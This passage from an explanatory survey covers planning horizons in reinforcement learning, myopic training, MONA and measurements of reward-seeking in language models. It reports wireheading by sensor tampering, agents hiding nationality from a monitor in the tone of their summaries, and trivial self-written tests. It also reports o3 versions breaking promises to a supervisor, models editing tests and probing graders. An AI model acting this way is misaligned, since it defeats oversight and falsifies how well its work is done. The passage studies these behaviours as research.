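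The power discounter has a similar problem. Its early short-sightedness is consistent with a horizon that grows with age, and it missed more than half of the available reward because of the delay. But under the printed formula, the first large reward is worth about 164 at step 1, while six small ones are worth about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the start. These experiments illustrate what each kind of discounting can do, but the parameter values at which these behaviours occur are unreliable for hyperbolic and power discounting.

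### What a six-step lookahead misses

In that world, the agent's lookahead was always long enough to reach the large reward. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested agents whose lookahead was often too short. The agents searched a 10 × 10 maze for one hidden tile that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step spent on it. All other steps gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agents discounted with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but had only enough computing power to simulate six.

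One agent considered every possible location of the tile at once, weighted by its probability. Another used Thompson sampling: it picked one location at random according to its beliefs, acted for six steps as if the tile were certainly there, and then picked again. Thompson sampling has the better theoretical guarantee, because its performance approaches the best possible in the long run in a very wide range of environments. In the maze, however, it did worse than the first agent, and its results varied more. In *AIXIJS*, the thesis that introduced the simulator, Aslanides (2016) reports that none of the 50 runs with Thompson sampling found the tile within the first 50 steps.

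When the Thompson sampler picked a location more than six steps away, none of the plans it could simulate reached that location, so the agent did nothing useful until it picked again. The other agent kept moving because each tile it visited and ruled out made the unvisited tiles more likely to give a reward.

A longer lookahead would have helped the Thompson sampler reach distant tiles, but it would also have made it waste more time on wrong guesses, since it keeps to each guess for the length of its lookahead. If the right tile gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step, four steps on a tile without a reward are enough to be more than 99 per cent sure that it is the wrong one. Aslanides knew of no good compromise. When he and his colleagues gave both agents a ten-step lookahead and the same computing time for each action, the Thompson sampler came closer to matching the other agent's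 performance, because considering one location at a time takes less computation.

The thesis also demonstrates wireheading. Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors, so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent at first explored the maze as usual, looking for the ordinary reward. Once the tile was within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. Afterwards every action gave the agent the maximum reward, and it did nothing useful.

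As with the delusion box, even an agent that discounts steeply would want this takeover once it was close enough. The short lookahead only delayed the takeover until the agent's ordinary task brought it near the tile. Aslanides designed the world to illustrate the problem, and the demonstration does not measure how often a limited lookahead would keep an agent away permanently.

### Shorter horizons for agents with poor models

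All these agents lost reward by being short-sighted, or gained nothing from it except a delay in taking over the signal. But a shorter horizon can help an agent whose model is imperfect, as Tětek and colleagues' bound suggested. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed this for agents that have to learn how their world works, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015).

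Their agent estimates the chances of moving from each state to each other state by counting what happened in a sample, and then finds the best policy for the estimated world. Two discount factors are involved. The researcher scores the policy with γₑ, while the agent plans with γ, which may be lower. The planning loss is the gap, scored with γₑ in the real world, between the best possible policy and the one the agent chose. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate Jiang and colleagues' bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

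loss ≤ [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2γ/(1−γ)²] × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2m )

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and m is the number of samples of each action in each state. N is the number of policies that are optimal for γ under at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

The first part is the loss from short-sightedness. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1−γₑ) to the researcher and 1/(1−γ) to the agent, which is the largest possible difference when rewards are between 0 and 1. This part is zero when the agent plans with the researcher's discount factor.

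The second part, the loss from errors in the model, grows with the square of the effective horizon. This is because an agent with a longer horizon relies on more of its uncertain predictions, and each error can distort its estimate of more future reward. A higher γ also tends to increase N, which gives the agent more ways to choose wrongly. With γ = 0 and known rewards, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in predicting the next state can't affect its choice.

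Collecting more data reduces only the second part, and this is why the best horizon grows with data. Write h for the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and C for 2 × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2m ). The bound is then

1/(1−γₑ) − h + C(h² − h)

If N stays fixed, this is smallest when h = 1/2 + 1/(2C). Since C is proportional to 1/√m, four times as much data halves C and nearly doubles the best horizon. For example, if C is 0.2, the best horizon is 3 steps. With four times the data it is 5.5 steps, and with sixteen times the data 10.5. The agent gains nothing by going beyond the researcher's own horizon. (Khetarpal and colleagues do a similar calculation but state that the best γ is 1 whenever C is below 1/2. The minimum is at (1−C)/(1+C) in that range too.)

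The bound is much too loose to use for choosing γ directly. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies. If the bound covers all of them and has to hold with 95 per cent probability, the γ that minimises it reaches 0.9 only with nearly 10,000 samples of each action in each state.

Simulated agents can benefit from longer horizons with far less data. Khetarpal and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' experiment in a random ten-state world, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples of each action in each state. More samples reduced the planning loss and raised the best γ. Mixing accurate prior knowledge into the agent's model had the same effects, so the model's accuracy matters whether it comes from samples or prior knowledge.

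### Horizons that lengthen with experience

An agent can also improve its model by using experience from similar tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues gave their agent 15 tasks in a row, each with slightly different transition probabilities and only five samples of each action in each state. For each new task, the agent combined the new samples with the average of its estimates from earlier tasks. It relied more on the average when the tasks were similar or there were few new samples.

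The agent was scored with a discount factor of γₑ = 0.99, which is a reasonable proxy for long-run reward in a ten-state world. At first, the best γ for planning was below 0.5, an effective horizon of less than two steps. After more tasks, it rose above 0.7, a horizon of more than three steps. When the tasks had little in common, the agent learned little about each new task from the earlier ones, and the best γ stayed near 0.5.

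The agent doesn't know the best γ in advance, so Khetarpal and colleagues tried two simple schedules that raise it as experience accumulates. Both did better than planning with a γ of 0.99 throughout. The schedule based on their version of the bound also beat the best constant γ, even though they chose that constant with hindsight. The gain therefore came from lengthening the horizon over time as well as from starting with a short one.

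These agents' planning horizons grow with age, like that of Hutter's quadratic discounter, but for a different reason. The quadratic discounter's horizon grows because of the weights that define its objective. Khetarpal and colleagues' agent has a fixed objective, and its γ starts low to limit errors while it has little information about its environment.

### Shorter horizons when the agent sees less

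More data doesn't help if an agent's observations leave out something important. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies how this missing information changes the best planning horizon.

They separate the planning loss into the loss an agent would suffer from its short horizon even with a perfect model, and the additional loss from planning with an imperfect one. Their bounds on both depend on how much the agent's choice of action can change its next state, and on how much states differ in value. If the choice has no effect on the next state, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing, because its choice affects only its immediate reward. They suggest that this may be true of a product recommender if today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's. If all states are worth nearly the same, choosing the wrong next state loses the agent little.

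An agent that can distinguish fewer states tends to need a shorter planning horizon and to lose less when its horizon is too short. Lefebvre and Durand generated random worlds with ten states and two actions, then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one. For each version, they lowered the discount factor γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the best policy changed. This threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states, and with a single state, γ = 0 was enough. The average loss from a short horizon was only a few per cent, and it shrank as more states were merged.

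These calculations treat states that look alike as equally likely, whatever the agent does, which can make a short horizon look safer than it is. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is rich or poor. Spending gives a reward of 1 when it is rich and 0.2 when it is poor, and always leaves it poor. Saving gives 0.5 either way. With even odds of being rich, spending appears to give 0.6 per step on average, so an agent with γ = 0 spends. But an agent that always spends is always poor after the first step, so its long-run reward is 0.2 per step instead of the 0.5 it would get by saving.

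Lefebvre and Durand also trained neural networks on Cartpole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. They trained ten networks for each combination of five discount factors (γ), from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, γ = 0.98 gave the highest reward. With moderate noise, some networks with a lower γ did better. With heavy noise, no discount factor was of any use. These results agree with the theory but do not isolate its mechanism, because γ also affects how easily a network learns.

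A longer lookahead can do the same harm as a higher γ if the agent's model is imperfect. *HaM-World* (2026) tested this with trained agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. It changed only the number of steps each agent simulated before acting. On all four tasks, the best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, three of the four agents earned between 9 and 86 per cent less than with their usual six, and planning took more than three times as long. The agents observed the environment again after every step, so they rarely needed an accurate prediction 20 steps ahead.

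### Long horizons that more data does not fix

In Jiang and colleagues' bound, enough data makes a long horizon safe, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that even a very large amount was not enough for several widely used algorithms. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying anything out itself. Their records contained up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual number.

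In the four tasks, simulated robots had to rearrange cubes, solve two button puzzles and walk through a giant maze. Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the cube task. The methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same kind of script, so the data were probably adequate. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough.

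Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the way most of these algorithms learn values, which is by adjusting the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next. If the goal is a thousand steps away, information about it has to pass through a thousand estimates, and each can add an error.

One simulation used a combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action for every state. One network learned from estimates one step ahead and another from estimates 64 steps ahead. In a lock with 4,096 states, looking 64 steps ahead reduces the number of successive estimates from 4,096 to 64. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step network's performance fell faster than the 64-step network's.

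Both networks used γ = 1, so they weighted every future reward equally, and the correct values were the same for both. "Horizon reduction" in this work therefore means that the agent still aims for the distant goal but learns about it in fewer, longer jumps, which is different from lowering γ. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, also divides the route into intermediate goals, and generally improved most with more data.

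When a simulated agent earns more reward with a lower γ, the shorter horizon may be compensating for a learning method that handles long delays badly, and a better method might remove the advantage. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would be better off caring less about the future.

Taking longer jumps has its own limits. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of a fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data in simple worlds with no randomness. For example, suppose a learner in the three-branch fork scores each branch by the first five steps after the choice. The middle and far branches both give zero reward on all five steps, so the learner could not discover that the far branch is better, however many times it tried them. It needs some way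 to connect each segment with what follows it.

### Rewards fitted to limited agents

A designer can change the agent's reward instead of improving its planning. In the world with payoffs of 4 and 1,000, the designer could add a reward of 5 for every onward move. An agent with γ = 0 would then always move onwards, because 5 is more than 4, and would collect the 33,000 that it would otherwise miss.

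Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned this idea into a general method. They distinguish the designer's objective, which scores the agent's behaviour, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Most research uses the same reward for both, but Sorg and colleagues treat the internal reward as another setting to adjust, like planning depth. They simulate the agent with many internal rewards and keep the one that leads to the highest score on the designer's objective.

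Their first experiment puts a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors connected at the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the bird can always see where it is. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten per step over a long run.

The bird discounts with γ = 0.99 but plans only d steps ahead, with d between 0 and 9. From the worst position, it needs to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that reaches the worm. If its lookahead is too short, every plan it simulates has zero value, so it moves at random even though it can see the worm.

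Sorg and colleagues built the internal reward from two ingredients:

internal reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second ingredient is 0 when the bird repeats an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so a positive b rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. With a = 1 and b = 0, the internal reward is the same as the designer's objective.

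For each planning depth, they searched for the best values of a and b by simulating lives of 10,000 steps, then tested the best pair over 200 lives of 200,000 steps each. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so only their ratio and signs matter, which makes the search much smaller.

The best internal reward was never worse than the objective, and its advantage depended on the planning depth:

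| Planning depth | Effect of the best internal reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the bird acts at random whatever its reward |
| 1 to 7 | More worms, in some cases as many as two extra steps of planning would bring |
| 8 or 9 | None, because the bird already finds the best route |

At intermediate planning depths, the second ingredient of the reward makes the bird search the corridors systematically. This eventually brings it close enough to the worm to plan the rest of the way, so it gets more food than it would if it were rewarded only for food.

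Changing the internal reward cannot improve the score of an agent that plans perfectly, because by definition such an agent already finds the behaviour with the highest expected score on the objective. A short-sighted agent falls below this maximum, so a different reward could improve its behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture more generally that unbounded agents need no separate internal reward, and their first experiment supports this.

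Perfect planning has to include more than unlimited lookahead, however. In the second experiment, the bird could look as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it, and couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. In the third, the bird's model could not represent a dark room in which two places looked the same. In the fourth, it could not represent how the wind from a fan depended on where the food was. The worms eaten per 1,000 steps were:

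| Limit on the agent | Random movement | Objective as reward | Best internal reward | Best possible or close to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm or remember its search | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot model the dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Cannot model the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the second experiment, the bird rewarded only for eating found a worm about every 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. With the best internal reward, it found one about every 13 steps. That reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something new as to eating. For the dark room and the wind, the best internal reward included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong. With this penalty, the bird learned to take the longer route around the area it couldn't predict.

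Aslanides's thesis contains a result that looks similar. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations collected more reward in the maze than the agent that sought reward, with the same lookahead and discounting. This was partly a coincidence, since the tile that gave the reward was also the only source of randomness once an agent had found it. But that doesn't explain why the reward seeker did so badly, and neither could Aslanides, who considered a software bug possible but unlikely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reward seeker needed a different internal reward.

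### Evolution as the designer

The same reasoning might apply to animals. The objective would be reproductive success, the internal reward would be whatever an animal finds pleasant or unpleasant, and natural selection would be the search process. Singh, Lewis and Barto explored this idea a year earlier in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), which Sorg and colleagues cite for its implications for natural agents.

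On this account, a real bird with limited foresight could leave more offspring if it inherited a tendency to find new places rewarding, as well as food. An experimenter who counted only food would miss the internal reward the bird gets from new places.

The simulations show that this mechanism could work, because an internal reward that differs from the objective can improve an agent's score on that objective. The advantage comes from a specific limit on the agent and disappears without it. The reward also doesn't have to suit one habitat exactly. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the best rewards between the dark room and the wind worlds, each still did nearly as well in the other world. A version with rounded numbers also did nearly as well. If natural rewards are similarly robust, selection would not have to find precise values or start again whenever the environment changed.

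These simulations cannot show that evolution produced any animal's drives this way. Sorg and colleagues chose the ingredients of the internal reward because they already knew what the agent lacked, and the search had only two or three numbers to adjust. Natural selection can act only on whatever variation genes happen to produce, and each variant is tested over a few noisy lifetimes instead of millions of simulated steps.

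The ideal agent in the second experiment also explores, because it keeps track of where it has looked and allows for the worm being somewhere else. An animal that explores might therefore have an inherited taste for novelty that makes up for poor planning, or it might be planning well with incomplete information. Telling these apart requires separate evidence of how far ahead the animal can plan.

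## Training neural networks on short-horizon objectives

When an agent calculates its plans explicitly, its horizon is a setting in a program. A neural network trained by reward may have no such setting. Its designer chooses the horizon of the training objective, which determines which consequences of an action count when training makes that action more or less likely. The network that results may pursue reward over a longer or shorter span, and researchers have to work out which from its behaviour, as they do with animals. (BoMAI avoids this gap only because its episodes are part of its mathematical definition.)

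The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Its main example is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode always presses the button and averages about −9 per episode over many episodes, while an agent that looks further ahead doesn't press it and gets 0.

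The essay treats pressing the button as the desirable behaviour. Refusing to press it means giving up reward now for more reward later, and a network that behaved well in training only so that it could pursue another goal afterwards might be making the same kind of trade. A designer who could reliably produce agents that press the button would have some protection against such a network.

### What an episode boundary selects for

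According to one argument, training should make networks short-sighted. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score. If the score covers only the current episode, each refusal to press the button lowers it by 1. Gradient descent should therefore weaken whatever makes the network refuse, until the network no longer gives up current reward for reward in later episodes.

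Training on a short-horizon objective penalises a network for giving up reward in the current episode to gain more in later ones, but only if the network has opportunities to do so during training. Often it has none, because the environment resets after each episode and nothing carries over. A network that pursues reward only in the current episode may then behave exactly like one that also pursues reward in later episodes. Both get the same reward, so training favours neither.

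Training may produce whichever kind is easier to find, and that could be the far-sighted one. Suppose a network has learned to discount by a factor of 0.99 per step within its episodes. If it is then used where one episode affects the next, it may apply the same discount across the boundary. A penalty of 10 that arrives 100 steps after the button press would count as 3.7, so the network would not press. It would press only if the penalty came at least 230 steps later.

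Training with γ = 0 would remove any reward for discounting in this way, but not the ability to plan. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) can still write coherent paragraphs. Working out where a sentence is going helps a model predict its next word, so a one-step objective can encourage planning. However, this planning improves the current prediction and doesn't require the model to make a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

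Even an agent that cares only about its current reward might refuse to press the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives several possible reasons. The agent may expect its predecessor to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 but loses 10, for a total of −9. If it refuses, its predecessor probably refused too, and its total is 0. The agent may also be unsure which step it is at. Suppose that pressing the button at any time takes 10 reward from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being past that step should then refuse. Finally, a short-sighted agent might have a different goal, such as never pressing the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to predict what it will do.

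The essay suggests designing agents that ignore the first two considerations, but finds no existing decision theory that meets all its requirements. A commenter points out that the training method also matters, since methods that adjust individual actions should discourage an agent from cooperating with its past and future selves, while methods that select among whole policies may encourage such cooperation.

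### An outer loop that brings back later effects

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested this. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

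Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now but reduces the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The agents learned with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), which counts only immediate reward, so they were supposed to defect, and under ordinary training nearly all of them did.

The experiment then added an outer training loop called population-based training. It trains many agents in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast the agents learn. Each agent's score was its reward on the last step before the comparison.

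With this outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate. A habitual cooperator has usually cooperated on the step before the comparison, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though each agent's own learning rule still ignores the next step. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent. It was also more common with more frequent comparisons, which give the outer loop more chances to copy such an agent.

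Krueger and colleagues identified two mechanisms by testing each separately. In the first, the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the agents do. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps, the agents again cooperated, but they did not when the outer loop counted the reward from only one step.

The second mechanism needs no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the average reward for each action. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and gets a reward of 0, while most of its defection follows defection and gets −0.5. The two estimates can therefore end up about equal. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of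 the time. This resembles the essay's argument about similar predecessors, except that the agent does not reason about them.

The effect also appeared in a prediction task. Guessing too high for one quantity increased the current error but made another quantity easier to predict at the next step. Population-based training often produced these inflated guesses, while ordinary training did not.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperative acts benefited a different agent. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most conditions, although it still reached 20 per cent when ten agents were compared at every step.

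The remedy did not work in a larger simulation, where networks recommended news and scored points for predicting what users would click. Each recommendation could change a user's interests or drive the user away. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. Among equally accurate networks, population-based training caused larger changes only above about 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable networks could exploit their influence on users.

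The experiments show that setting γ to 0 is not enough to make a learner ignore later effects. They don't measure how often this problem arises in practice, because the prisoner's dilemma agents were tiny, most with a single adjustable number, and the researchers built the temptation into every environment. A developer who trains several versions of a system and keeps the one that scores best could apply similar selection by hand, if each version's score depends on what it did earlier.

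### MONA: one-step training with an overseer's foresight

Short-sighted training has another disadvantage, because many useful tasks require foresight. MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt by Farquhar and colleagues to supply foresight without training the agent on later rewards. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, while a MONA agent learns to maximise

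reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Without this approval, an agent with γ = 0 has no preference at the three-branch fork, because every branch starts with zero reward. If the overseer's approval equals each branch's discounted value at γ = 0.95, the agent takes the far branch. If the overseer counts only the first five steps, the agent takes the near branch. MONA's approval resembles the internal rewards that Sorg and colleagues fitted to their short-sighted bird, but it comes from an overseer's judgement instead of a search over simulated lives.

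MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer would not want, and in the multi-step kind, an early action sets up a later payoff. Under MONA, the early action gets no credit for the later payoff, so training does not reinforce it. This can work even if the overseer would not recognise the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments by comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards could affect what the agent learned about earlier actions.

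In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the ten tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore earn more reward by writing tests that were correct but very easy.

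In the second, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary, in which a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The best possible average was therefore 1 with nationality and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without it.

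In the third experiment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both into the hole. The approval was based on the value of behaving as intended, which was calculated in advance.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
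|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher measured reward, but worse code on separate tests | Lower measured reward, but better code on separate tests |
| Loans | Average reward above 0.4, using nationality | Average reward about 0.4, without using nationality |
| Camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

The language-model results were consistent across ten training runs in the first environment and five in the second. After about 500 training steps on the coding task, the ordinary agent often repeated one easy test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The size of the difference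 may therefore not carry over to normal use.

In the loan task, both agents almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. The ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, for whom the correct decision was to accept, than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

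The researchers varied the training horizon in the grid from one step to the whole 50-step episode. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Similarly, a reward signal that takes longer to take over is safer from agents that don't look far enough ahead. Further training with MONA also undid the behaviour in a neural network that already blocked the camera every time, teaching it to push in a single box instead.

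Farquhar and colleagues also built a fourth environment, a series of auctions, but left it out of their main results because the findings were inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but did not settle on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### Foresight moves to the overseer

A MONA agent can perform well on long tasks only if the approval reflects what will happen later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future value of acting optimally, the best one-step policy is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the future value of following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In both cases, somebody has to supply the estimate of future value that an agent would learn from experience in ordinary training.

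In the grid experiment, adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less likely to solve the task. A somewhat longer horizon could compensate, because the agent then found more of the route itself. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

The source of the approval matters as much as its accuracy. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and used the reward from that copy's decision as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this influenced the copy. The objective still covered only one step, but the approval included the later reward. MONA therefore protects against this only if the overseer approves actions because they seem useful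 in advance, not because they turned out well.

Relying on an overseer's approval limits what a MONA agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. In the loan task, the loss in measured reward was intended, since the extra reward came from using nationality. In other tasks, the lost reward may come from good strategies that nobody understands yet. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

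MONA also does not stop an agent from gaining reward through a single deceptive action, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers or giving the overseer a misleading explanation. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing tasks into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable agent might still do serious damage in one step.

A longer training horizon doesn't always increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small problem in which an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 and one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91, a more extreme case of the reversal at the two-branch fork. They also acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. One-step training would not necessarily remove far-sighted goals that a network might have acquired in some other way.

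### Whether language models pursue reward

MONA's experiments measured whether agents found ways to earn more reward, but a network can do this without having reward as its goal, if training has simply reinforced the actions that earned it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the goal more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

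Telling a model what the grader wants might make it suspect a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of realistic memos, articles and other documents about a fictional grader and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and the rival preferred another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed a model acting on it. If both copies followed the grader's preference, this suggested reward-seeking.

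The rival was necessary because a model that acts to please users might infer their preferences from the grader's. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended authority in most cases, but on three of four tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced much smaller changes. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

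A further experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

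The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it trained on the documents. Believing that leadership wanted honesty therefore had little effect while the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from breaking promises. The early and late versions differed similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify records.

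Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had probably learned something more general than how to edit tests.

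These results are fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the evidence on whether it grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model. The document training might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs during a task. If the method shows no effect in another model, the reason may be that it failed to change that model's beliefs.

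Behaviour in other evaluations also suggests that models seek information about how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In up to a third of runs on some tests, versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader.

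These experiments do not establish the time span over which the models pursue reward. A model that pursues only a high score on its current task would follow the grader, but so would a model with a long-term goal that seeks high scores to stop developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues say their definition deliberately covers both. Their tasks were also mostly short, and following the grader did not require a model to give up reward on one task for more on another.

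Testing how far ahead a model pursues reward would require giving it a choice between a higher score now and higher scores later. For example, researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that a lower score now leads to higher scores on later tasks, and another on documents saying that a lower score now has no effect on later scores. If the first copy accepted lower scores more often, this would be evidence that it was pursuing reward beyond the current episode. If the two copies behaved alike, the model might be short-sighted, or it might not have absorbed or believed the documents.

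## Experiments on how far ahead animals and people choose

Psychologists have long given animals and people a choice between more reward now and more reward later. A subject who takes the early reward may not care about the later one, or may not foresee it. Both explanations often predict the same choice, so whether an experiment can distinguish them depends on the design of its task.

### Matching and melioration

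In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons divided their pecks between two keys in roughly the same proportions as the food they got from each. This became known as the matching law:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards they produced. The law can be rearranged as R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, so both options give the same number of rewards per response. In melioration, the animal keeps shifting towards whichever option currently gives more rewards per response, until the two are equal.

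Equalising returns does not always earn an animal the most reward. In a common design, a ratio key delivers food after a varying number of pecks. An interval key makes food available after a varying time, even while the bird is pecking elsewhere, and the food stays available until the bird next pecks that key. The bird therefore earns the most by working mainly on the ratio key and checking the interval key now and then.

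For example, suppose steady pecking on the ratio key yields 4 rewards per minute and the interval key makes 2 rewards available per minute. A bird that spends 10 per cent of its time on the interval key can collect almost 2 + 0.9 × 4, or 5.6 rewards per minute. But the interval key then yields nearly 20 rewards per minute spent on it, so a meliorating bird spends more time there. It stops shifting when it spends half its time on each key, because both then yield 4 rewards per minute spent on them. Its total is then also 4 per minute, the same as if it never used the interval key.

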